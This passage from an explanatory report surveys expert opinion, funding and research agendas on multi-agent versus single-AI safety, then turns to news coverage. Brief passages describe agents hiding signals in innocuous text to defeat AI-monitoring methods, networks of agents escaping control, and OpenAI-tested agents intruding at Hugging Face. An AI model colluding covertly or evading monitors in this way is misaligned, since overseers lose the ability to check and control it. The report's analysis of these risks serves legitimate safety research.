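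There is also little sign that respondents split into a single-AI camp and a many-AI camp. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, Clarke replied that some scenarios were correlated, but only weakly. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

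Another reader tried to turn the probabilities into research priorities by matching each scenario with a field of work that might prevent it. By this method, work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest problems of alignment. Clarke doubted that the survey could support this conclusion, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misaligned AI less likely. To find out which work experts would prioritize, a survey has to ask them about the work directly.

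### Research priorities, early 2025

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked researchers to rate them. The study came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that had earlier counted safety papers by leading AI companies. It invited 515 researchers, starting with those who had written important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded, about one in ten. They chose areas they knew and made 546 assessments in all, about ten each.

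For each area, the experts rated their agreement with two claims from 1 to 5. The *importance* claim was that solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The *tractability* claim was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

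| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 7 | Measures and tests for multi-agent systems | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
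| 11 | Safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

Multi-agent security shows how the score works. Seven people rated its importance, and their ratings add up to 32. Six people rated its tractability, and theirs add up to 24. The promise score is therefore

(32 ÷ 7) × (24 ÷ 6) = 4.57 × 4.00 = 18.29.

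O'Brien and colleagues give the tractability of multi-agent security as 4.00 in their table but as 4.14 at one point elsewhere. The published score and rank fit 4.00, because 4.14 would produce a score of about 18.9 and sixth place.

The exact ranks mean very little with so few raters. If one of the six people had rated tractability a point lower, multi-agent security would have scored 17.5 and ranked 11th, while a point higher would have put it sixth. The top-ranked area's position is even less reliable, since only three people rated its importance.

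A somewhat more reliable result is that every area in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30. This was true of only one other category, tests for dangers in particular domains such as hacking or biological weapons. However, O'Brien and colleagues could rank only 76 of the 105 areas, because two or fewer people had rated the importance or tractability of the other 29, so the top 30 is less selective than it sounds.

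The people who rated multi-agent research had chosen to do so, and some of them probably work on it. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether experts favoured their own subjects. But the same bias could have raised the ratings of every area, and several topics in machine learning theory still ranked near the bottom. Self-interest alone is therefore a poor explanation of the multi-agent results, unless researchers in that field favour their own work more than other researchers do.

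The high scores are also consistent with the small share of safety papers on multi-agent topics, since people who know a small field can still think it is important. O'Brien and colleagues took the scores as a sign of growing concern about interactions between advanced AI systems, but the survey can't show growth because there is no earlier round to compare it with.

The scores are also weak evidence about who will hold power. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately excluded research on policy and governance, so a project on how two states might avoid a race to superintelligence was ineligible for the list. The threshold for severe harm was low enough to include a bad industrial accident, so a respondent could give multi-agent safety a 5 without having a view on whether one AI will dominate the world.

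### Severity ratings, late 2025

The largest of the three surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers both AI systems and the people who control them. In it, 272 experts from 37 countries judged the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, including multi-agent risks.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. Some were invited and others volunteered. They judged only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their greatest concerns.

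For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They were told to assume "Business as Usual", with no additional precautions specific to AI, according to the wording that MIT FutureTech, one of the two research groups behind the study, published with its charts. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

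The mean severity is an average of the five levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by the points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which a risk receives 20 points for negligible harm, 30 for minor, 30 for substantial, 15 for severe and 5 for catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55.

Four of the 24 types have the most to do with polarity:

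| Type of risk | Experts who claimed knowledge | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Same, with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | 3.44 or less | above 5% | 5% to 10% |

The limits in the last two rows follow from other results. Neither type was among the five most severe, the fifth of which scored 3.44. With practical precautions, all 24 types kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, but only five stayed above 10%, and multi-agent risks were not among them. These limits allow any rank from sixth to last, so the study neither contradicts nor confirms the high priority that O'Brien's respondents gave to multi-agent research.

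Competitive dynamics and power centralization are both about human actors. "Competitive dynamics" refers to AI developers or states racing for an advantage and releasing unsafe systems as a result, so it needs at least two rivals. "Power centralization" refers to power and wealth becoming concentrated among those who own or control powerful AI. The experts rated both risks highly, and the two can easily occur together, even though one comes from having several powers and the other from having too few. For example, three companies might race one another and end up holding most of the market between them.

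The 18% for power centralization is not a forecast that one actor will take over, because the category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which can happen in a world with hundreds of AI companies. An expert could count either a permanent dictatorship or $100 billion in losses that fall mostly on the poor as "catastrophic." The difference between 18.0% and 16.6% is too small to matter, because their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely.

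The two risks differed more clearly in how much the experts thought precautions would help. They judged that practical and cost-effective measures would lower the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, but from power centralization by only about 7. Starting figures cannot explain this difference, because power centralization started higher and, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. The experts seem to have thought a race easier to restrain than the concentration of power, although they may have had different precautions in mind.

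A separate question avoided the problem of specialists rating only their own subjects by asking every expert to choose, from all 24 types, up to three that worried them most over the next five years. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5% of experts, after weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If choices had been spread evenly, each type would have received at most 12.5%. Competitive dynamics, multi-agent risks and AI pursuing its own goals were all outside the top five. Fewer than a third of the experts chose any one type, so they did not agree on a single greatest danger.

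The experts' written comments address the question of one AI or many more directly. One participant expected the next five years to bring a growing number of narrow AI agents, each pursuing a limited goal such as maximising profit or managing a power grid, rather than a single superintelligence. This participant therefore put less weight on extreme outcomes, reasoning that a lone superintelligence would be either safe or catastrophic, whereas many smaller systems could do economic and social damage that falls between the two.

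A second participant worried more about many connected agents working faster than people can supervise them than about a sudden takeoff by the first artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of what people can). Another chose both kinds of danger, citing AI with its own goals "for classic Bostrom/Yudkowsky reasons" and the risk that society would come to depend on millions of agents it could no longer switch off.

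One expert's comment suggests that the rating for multi-agent risks may be too low. The expert saw interactions between AIs mainly as making other risks worse, not as a separate risk. Someone with this view might record a cyberattack by cooperating agents under cyberattacks. It is unknown how many experts did this. Saeri and colleagues printed three to five comments on each risk, chosen partly because they reflected views that several experts shared, but did not count how many experts held each view.

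The percentages need to be read with caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The 24 types overlap, and the researchers warned in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) against adding their probabilities. The five-year horizon matters especially for polarity, because an expert who expects one company to dominate the world from 2035 had no reason to include that outcome in a rating that stops in 2030.

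### Comparing the answers

| | Clarke and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | August 2020 | December 2024 to March 2025 | September to November 2025 |
| Respondents | 75 of 135 invited | 53 of 515 invited | 272, some of them volunteers |
| What they judged | How likely a scenario is, given a catastrophe | How much good research in an area would do | How much harm a risk will cause by 2030 |
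| Harm in question | Existential catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $10 billion | Five levels, the highest over a million deaths or $100 billion |
| Option closest to "many AIs" | Several AIs that seek influence | Multi-agent research areas | Conflict, collusion and chain failures among AIs |
| Option closest to "one AI" | "Superintelligence" | None | None |

Takeover by one AI did not stand out from the other dangers in any of the surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2020 gave it about the same median as the other named scenarios, and the experts surveyed in 2025 did not place AI with its own goals among the five most severe risks. Both groups also worried about rivalry between people, in the form of war in 2020 and competitive dynamics in 2025. Respondents took options involving several AIs seriously wherever they were asked to judge them.

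Combining the numbers would be a mistake, because a person with consistent opinions could rate the same event differently in each survey. If trading agents from dozens of banks set off a market crash that cost $50 billion, O'Brien's respondents would have to treat it as severe harm. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the crash would fall between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which begin at $100 billion. It would not count in the 2020 survey, because humanity would recover.

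For the same reason, the results do not show a trend from fear of one AI in 2020 to fear of many in 2025. The two later surveys had no option for a single dominant AI, and their closest categories, such as AI pursuing its own goals, apply equally well to one system or to thousands.

A direct survey question about polarity would have to specify a date and whether it counts AI systems, companies or states. It would also need a test for dominance, such as whether any one actor controls more than half of the world's AI computing power in 2040, and it would have to allow for both good and bad outcomes. The estimates by Hanson and in *Fragmented Superintelligence* come close to answering such a question, but they concern different outcomes, and each is one author's judgement rather than a poll result.

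## Funding and research agendas

Respondents to O'Brien's survey judged what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve in each research area. In June 2026 a group of funders offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety projects lasting one to two years. Much of the earlier traceable funding for the subject came from a single Swiss donor. Funders' accounts and announcements give exact figures for some grants, but the largest sums usually cover several subjects.

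### One donor and its foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that the foundation now credits under its new name, Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation made the commitment public in May 2021 in a commentary in *Nature*.

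The Cooperative AI Foundation received $3.0 million from Macroscopic Ventures in 2024, one instalment of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). At that year's exchange rates, the instalment almost exactly equals the £2.36 million the foundation received in donations, so nearly all of its donations came from Macroscopic Ventures. The $11.4 million may be part of the original $15 million, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

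The trustees' report and the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* give these totals:

| Year | Income | Spending | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | None to institutions |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £1.81 million |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £1.03 million |

Grants fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024. Timing could explain part of the fall, because the foundation normally records a grant in the year of the offer, even if the research takes three years.

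Demand for the foundation's research grants did not fall in 2024. Slightly more than 350 people or teams applied, and the foundation funded three of them, for £657,000 in total, and asked two others to revise their proposals. It ended the year with £2.72 million in reserve, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending, though some of the money may already have been promised to earlier grantees who had yet to meet the conditions. Even so, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main reason the foundation turned down 99% of applicants. It responded by describing more precisely what it wanted and by asking only the best applicants for full proposals, which suggests that many had proposed work it was not looking for. Extra money may therefore increase the number of multi-agent safety papers only slowly at first.

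The foundation also supports doctoral students. It received 150 applications for its first fellowships, judged 30% relevant and of high quality, and chose 16 fellows, eight with full funding. For 2026 it chose 14 from 240 applications. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports a 35% increase in applications, but the increase from the 150 given in the accounts would be 60%.

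Even this foundation's grants do not all concern many AI systems. By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had described 12 research grants, worth roughly $3.1 million together. Several plainly fit the subject:

- $450,000 for tests of whether language models negotiate, cooperate or deceive in conversation.
- $347,424 for ways to measure cooperation among competing algorithms.
- $293,574 for a study of how self-interested agents that share a limited resource develop rules for using it.

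Another $233,264 went to a Harvard project on combining many people's preferences into instructions for one AI system. Critch and Krueger would label that project "multi/single", because it has many stakeholders and one system.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) had described five more grants by July 2025. Only one of the 17 grants has international security as its stated subject. That grant, of 373,000 Swedish kronor (about $39,000), went to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for a preliminary study of the dangers that interacting AI agents might pose to peace. Most of the others fund research on bargaining, norms and teamwork among agents, which would matter whether or not power in the world is widely spread.

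The foundation's accounts also leave out money that its backer gives directly. The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory for AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* mention a direct gift of another $3 million to the same laboratory from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, about as much as the 12 described grants combined.

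### Programmes with several subjects

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes new technologies, included multipolar scenarios in its grant programme from the start. The institute says it offered $1–1.2 million a year for three areas it considered under-explored: computer security, brain technology, and simulations and game theory that could help create "safe multipolar AI scenarios". In 2024 it raised the annual total to $1.5–2 million and the number of areas to four, according to its *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*.

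The programme then grew again. The Foresight Institute's *New $5M RFPs, tickets for Vision Weekend, grants deadline* announced $5 million a year for 39 areas in four categories, one of which was safe multi-agent scenarios. The institute has elsewhere put the yearly total for its work on secure AI and brain-inspired AI at $3–5 million. It gives no separate figure for multi-agent projects. Splitting the $5 million equally among the four categories would give them $1.25 million a year. The multi-agent call lists three topics, and if these are three of the 39 areas, an equal split by area would give them about $385,000.

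Some of the projects are closely related to multipolar futures. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* lists a past grant for a computer model of "multipolar and game-theoretic dynamics" among AI systems, and another for methods of detecting collusion in large populations of agents. In the same call, the institute warned applicants that the programme was changing focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in its next round. A fundsforNGOs listing with a May 2026 deadline includes "Decentralized and Cooperative AI" among its areas, along with private AI and AI for security.

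The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds technology that would let AI agents bargain and make agreements on people's behalf without trusting one another. Its programme, Scaling Trust, includes an "Arena", which ARIA describes as a physical space where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, and others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. The Arena should open in early 2027, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*.

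The programme's total funding is unclear. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offers £100,000 to £3 million per grant, with a lower ceiling of £2 million for teams that build software tools, and plans for 11 to 21 teams and research centres outside the Arena. The total could therefore be anywhere from £1.5 million to £57 million. A notice on a Northern Irish business website, *ARIA Scaling Trust*, mentions "nearly £50 million", but it is unclear whether that is for Scaling Trust alone or for a wider initiative on trust. Either way, ARIA probably has more money for secure dealings among agents than the Cooperative AI Foundation has for all its work.

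### The joint call of 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million in funding, the clearest large sum in this area. The funders are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder of research), the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. If they award all of it, the total will be seven or eight times what the Cooperative AI Foundation gave in grants in 2024.

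The funders want four kinds of work. Researchers can build test environments, such as simulated markets in which agents from several organisations trade. They can study how groups of agents acquire abilities that single agents lack, and how networks of agents fail. They can try to break the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation or make binding promises. Or they can develop ways to watch large populations of agents in real use and limit the harm they do.

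The Cooperative AI Foundation's call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, notes that most present systems are teams of agents under one organisation, and asks for work on agents that different organisations control. A study of the insurer's internal claims system, which falls in Reid and colleagues' first tier, would therefore be a poor fit. Applicants must also explain why companies would not solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. The funders exclude advocacy for particular laws, and companies can take part in projects but not lead them.

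Grants run up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. The whole sum would pay for ten grants of the largest size or 33 of $300,000. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and decisions are due in the autumn.

Most of the money in this call will probably go to research on settings where many different actors control many AI systems, which is rare among the funding described here. But this is weak evidence of what the funders expect in the long run, since rules for trade among the AI agents of a thousand firms would be useful this decade even if one company or state came to dominate in the next.

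### Comparison with general safety funding

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) offered $40 million for technical AI safety research in a 2025 call that listed 21 research areas. These included attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, models that only pretend to share their makers' goals, and methods for understanding a model's inner workings. None was devoted to multi-agent safety, though the nearest one included coded messages that models might pass to one another, a form of collusion. This does not prove that the funder rejected such work, and it had earlier paid Robin Hanson to analyse a multipolar scenario.

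Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also started a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners. It supports AI safety in general, including independent tests of advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at over $10 million, so one 2026 call for multi-agent safety is about as large as the whole fund was.

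| Funder and programme | Sum | Subjects covered | Part for interacting AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation, grants in 2024 | £1.03 million | Cooperative AI | Most |
| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 call | Up to $10 million | Agents with different controllers | All |
| Foresight Institute, per year | $4.5–5.5 million | Four categories | Cannot be separated |
| ARIA, trust programme or initiative | Nearly £50 million | Secure coordination, digital and physical | Cannot be separated |
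| Macroscopic Ventures, grants in 2025 | About $30 million | Conflict, misuse of AI, AI welfare | Cannot be separated |
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Over $10 million | AI safety in general | Cannot be separated |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | $40 million | 21 areas of AI safety | No area of its own |

Adding up the rows would not give a meaningful total, because they mix yearly budgets with single funding calls, and money paid with money offered. It would also count some money twice, since Macroscopic Ventures funds the Cooperative AI Foundation, which helps fund the joint call.

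The totals reported for Macroscopic Ventures are a poor measure of funding for cooperative AI. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts the donor's grants at around $30 million in 2025 and lists its aims as reducing conflict, preventing misuse of AI by malevolent people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives a figure of up to $100 million a year, but that includes investments and work on animal welfare. Counting either sum as funding for cooperative AI would overstate the field's income many times over. The donor's work against "fanatical actors" who might misuse AI could even count as preparation for a single-actor scenario, if the fear is that such a person gains lasting control.

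Multi-agent work's share of funding, like its share of papers, depends on what is counted. The joint call and Open Philanthropy's call total $50 million, and 20% of that is for multi-agent work, about ten times its share of safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences. But the two calls are over a year apart, and they exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, which may well be the largest item. Any two prominent announcements are therefore likely to be a poor sample of safety funding.

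None of these sums can be divided into money for single-actor scenarios and money for multipolar ones. A grant for detecting deception in a model could help prevent a takeover by one AI and also help two rival states check each other's systems.

Philanthropic funding for safety papers is concentrated, though most papers credit no philanthropic funder. The count of safety papers at the three conferences also included a full-text search of about 2,300 of them for links to a chosen list of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers (about 5% of those searched), the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy therefore received 87% of the credits that went to these three.

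Those credits count small and large grants equally. The search also missed an estimated 10% of links to organisations and covered only the listed funders. The change over time is more informative, with the share of safety papers linked to a listed organisation or funder falling from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The established safety funders are important to one another's networks, but most of the field's recent growth came from researchers with no recorded link to them. These figures don't show whether a large funder can steer those researchers through the topics it lists.

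### Four research agendas

A funder that wants to support multi-agent safety research has to say what the subject includes. Four documents have done much to define it. Two came out in 2020, before most people had used a language model, and two in 2025, when companies were already selling agents.

Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020) starts from delegation, or handing a task to an AI system. People who delegate need to understand the system, tell it what they want and keep control of it. Each of these becomes harder as the number of people and systems grows. For example, five governments that share an assistant must agree on an instruction before they can give it. The report sorts research by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, which makes it the agenda closest to the question of who holds power.

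*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues published later in 2020, asks instead what abilities agents need in order to cooperate. It divides them into understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as rules and reputations. These abilities can also do harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent able to commit to a fair bargain could also commit to a threat, so the foundation tries to favour research that helps cooperation more than coercion. In 2025 it paid a researcher at Uppsala University 639,830 kronor, about $66,000, to find ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce.

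*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, classifies the ways groups of agents can do harm and lists research that might help with each. Much of that research is about testing. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers test their systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact, and they call for simulations that test a model with many kinds of partners and opponents.

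*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers how artificial general intelligence might arrive. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, highly capable AI could emerge from a coordinated network of specialised systems, each with its own tools, data and memory, even though no single system has general ability. Such a network could be one centre of power or many. Tomašev and colleagues propose containing these networks in controlled markets with records, reputations and human oversight. Their idea is close to Drexler's 2019 account of AI services, but they give more attention to what happens if the network as a whole escapes control.

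The people and organisations behind the four agendas overlap, so the agendas are not four independent signs of demand. Dafoe works at Google DeepMind and chaired the Cooperative AI Foundation until May 2025. Lewis Hammond, the lead author of the 2025 report, is the foundation's research director. Jesse Clifton, one of his main co-authors, makes grants for Macroscopic Ventures and became a trustee of the foundation in June 2025. The joint call cites three documents as its inspiration, each produced by one of the organisations that issued the call. Such overlap is normal in a young field, where the people who know a subject best also advise its funders. But it makes the call better evidence that a small group's priorities are reaching larger funders than that many groups arrived at the same view separately.

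### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

In the ambulance example, miscoordination blocks the road because one driving model pulls right and the other pulls left. Testing each model separately would not reveal the problem, which arises only from the combination.

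The simplest form of conflict is a social dilemma, in which each side does best by taking advantage of the other, but both lose when both do it. For example, if two fishing firms let AI agents decide how much to take from the same lake, each firm profits most when its agent overfishes and the other's holds back, but both firms lose when both agents overfish.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
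| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A overfishes** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A earns 8 by overfishing and 6 by holding back. If B overfishes, A earns 3 by overfishing and 2 by holding back. An agent that faithfully serves A will therefore overfish in either case, and so will B's agent. Both firms end with 3 when they could have had 6. Both agents have obeyed their owners, so aligning each agent better with its owner would not help. A way to make binding agreements would help, which is why commitment is such a large part of these agendas. Hammond and colleagues also list military uses and extortion under the heading of conflict, where the losses could be far worse than those from overfishing.

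Collusion can arise without any agreement. Suppose that two shops buy an item for £10, sell it for £15, and split 100 customers a day equally, so each earns £250 a day. If one shop cuts its price to £14, it takes all the customers and earns £400 on the first day. If the rival's pricing agent matches the cut the next morning, both shops then earn only £200 a day. The first shop has gained £150 once but earns £50 less each day after that, so from the fifth day on it is worse off than if it had kept its price at £15. Two pricing agents could learn this by trial and error and keep the price at £15 without exchanging a message. Customers would pay more, and regulators would find no agreement to punish.

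Agents that can exchange messages can also, for example, hide a signal in text that looks innocent to people. Such signals could also defeat debate and other safety methods that use one AI to check another.

Of the three, conflict is the closest to a multipolar scenario, though fishing firms under an ordinary government differ greatly from rival superintelligences. Collusion among copies of one model could instead bring a single actor closer to dominance.

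Hammond and colleagues add seven "risk factors", conditions that can make any of the failures more likely. One is private information, which can leave allies working at cross purposes and lead rivals to misjudge how far the other will go. Errors can spread from agent to agent through networks, and systems that adapt to one another can fall into feedback loops. Agents may be unable to make promises that others believe, and attackers can exploit the connections between them. Competition can also select for agents with undesirable traits, which is close to Critch's argument about automated companies.

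The remaining factor, "emergent agency", is the most relevant to how many powers there are. A group of harmless systems may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has. If this happened on a large scale, a multipolar scenario with thousands of separate agents could end with a single dominant actor that nobody had built on purpose, without any of the agents having won a race.

### The place of the subject in shared priorities

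Documents written with input from many countries and companies are a check on the enthusiasm of a small field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on after a meeting in May 2026. Its research agenda is meant to complement the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks.

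The main report has four parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them, and making society more resilient. None of its chapter or section titles mentions multi-agent systems, although one section is about infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The executive summary lists three sets of priorities that had become critical over the previous year, which concern growing misuse, openly released models that nearly match the best closed ones, and AI that resists oversight. None of the three sets is specifically about interactions between AI systems.

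To counter cyberattacks, the contributors want ways to monitor groups of deployed agents so that defenders can detect a coordinated campaign. For agents in the economy, they want adversarial tests of several agents working together. In the companion report on managing agents, the principle of multi-agent stability takes up about three of some thirty pages. Casper and Mindermann say that practices for multi-agent systems are among the less mature ones and are still being researched. A developer would find fewer established tools for following this principle than for limiting an agent's permissions, for instance.

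A small organisation can influence what policy documents contain. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which had an average of six employees at the time, took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and presented an early version of Hammond's report to the working groups. The foundation says that later drafts included most of the multi-agent risks it had proposed for the code's list.

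## News coverage and the agent incidents of 2026

Most people learn about advanced AI from journalists. Researchers have sorted tens of thousands of news articles by the AI risks they mention, but in the large studies they did not record how many actors hold power in each story. In 2026, reporters covered two cases involving large groups of AI agents. One was Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The other was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Many reporters called the OpenAI agents a "swarm", which can suggest a world of many AI powers, although one company was running all of them.

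### What the large news studies counted

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GDELT, a database that indexes online news, to find articles containing any of 40 terms such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They could download 31,252 articles, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list the harms each one linked to AI. GPT-4o listed at least one harm for 12,385 articles, about two-thirds of them American. It then assigned each harm to one of the seven main categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and its labels mostly matched those of human coders on a test sample.

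Adding up the figures for the six countries gives these totals. An article can appear in several rows.

| Category of harm | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4,477 | 36.1% |
| Malicious use of AI | 4,099 | 33.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 2,494 | 20.1% |
| AI failures and safety problems | 2,366 | 19.1% |
| Misinformation | 2,359 | 19.0% |
| Privacy and security | 1,850 | 14.9% |
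| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 1,150 | 9.3% |

None of these categories distinguishes scenarios with one powerful AI from scenarios with many. The study used the repository's earlier list of risk types, which did not yet include multi-agent risks. Two types on that list, power centralization and competition between developers or states, do concern polarity. Both belong to the socioeconomic category, along with job losses and the energy use of data centres, and the study gives results only for whole categories. An article about two countries racing to build superintelligence would therefore fall in the same category as one about a data centre's electricity use.

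The study also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from a media-bias website. Right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, often complaining that AI systems were biased against conservatives, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Under AI failures, examples from left-leaning outlets tended to involve unreliable chatbots, while those from right-leaning outlets included human extinction and loss of control over civilisation. These examples are illustrations, not counts, and right-leaning outlets published only about 6% of the American articles in the study.

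The same three researchers analysed a larger sample in a companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covered 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. This time two of them read 1,060 short summaries of harms and added categories whenever the existing ones did not fit. One new category, "existential risks", covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. It appeared in 7.24% of the articles, or about 1,180, compared with 50.6% for harms to society and 32.9% for violations of legal rights. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

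The 7.24% figure is probably a little too high. In the test sample, GPT-4o found 95% of the existential risks that the human coders had found, but a quarter of the harms it labelled existential belonged in other categories. If it made the same errors throughout, the true share would be nearer 6%. The instructions printed in the study define existential threats as unequal access to AI. This looks like a copying mistake, since GPT-4o's answers fit the label much better than the definition.

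Another new category, the concentration of power and AI resources in a few companies or governments, comes closer to a single-actor scenario. The human coders put 22 of the 1,060 summaries in it (2.1%), compared with 38 for existential risks (3.6%). GPT-4o recognised only 27% of the 22, so the researchers left the category out of their main results. A method that works well on stories about extinction can therefore miss most stories about who holds power, perhaps because stories about extinction use more distinctive vocabulary.

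The two studies share a team, a database and a period, so they are not independent. Both also could not retrieve most of the articles they had selected, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. The six-country study retrieved 17.5% of its selected articles and the 27-country study 26.2%.

The most recent of the large studies, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, October 2026), examines the lesson of each news story. It covers 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI and 4,000 were a comparison group on other subjects. Two language models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to keywords, such as "risk" and "accountability" for caution, or "progress" and "opportunity" for innovation.

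North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but North American news was gloomier in general. The estimated chance of a negative tone was 33.1% for its AI stories and 40.8% for the comparison stories, compared with less than 15% for AI stories in the other regions. When Piper and Pearman controlled for tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points, so much of the apparent alarm about AI may come from the habits of North American journalism. The scheme does not record the number of actors, so a story about one AI escaping its makers and a story about two governments racing each other would both count as caution.

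None of the three studies has a category for interacting AI systems or for a single superintelligence. No one has measured how news coverage divides between single-actor and multipolar scenarios, and the split can't be worked out from the published figures, because an article about extinction may involve one AI, several, or no stated number. All three samples end in autumn 2024, before the events of 2026.

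### After ChatGPT

An older study shows how quickly one event can change coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The monthly average rose a little more than sixfold, from 132 articles to 842.

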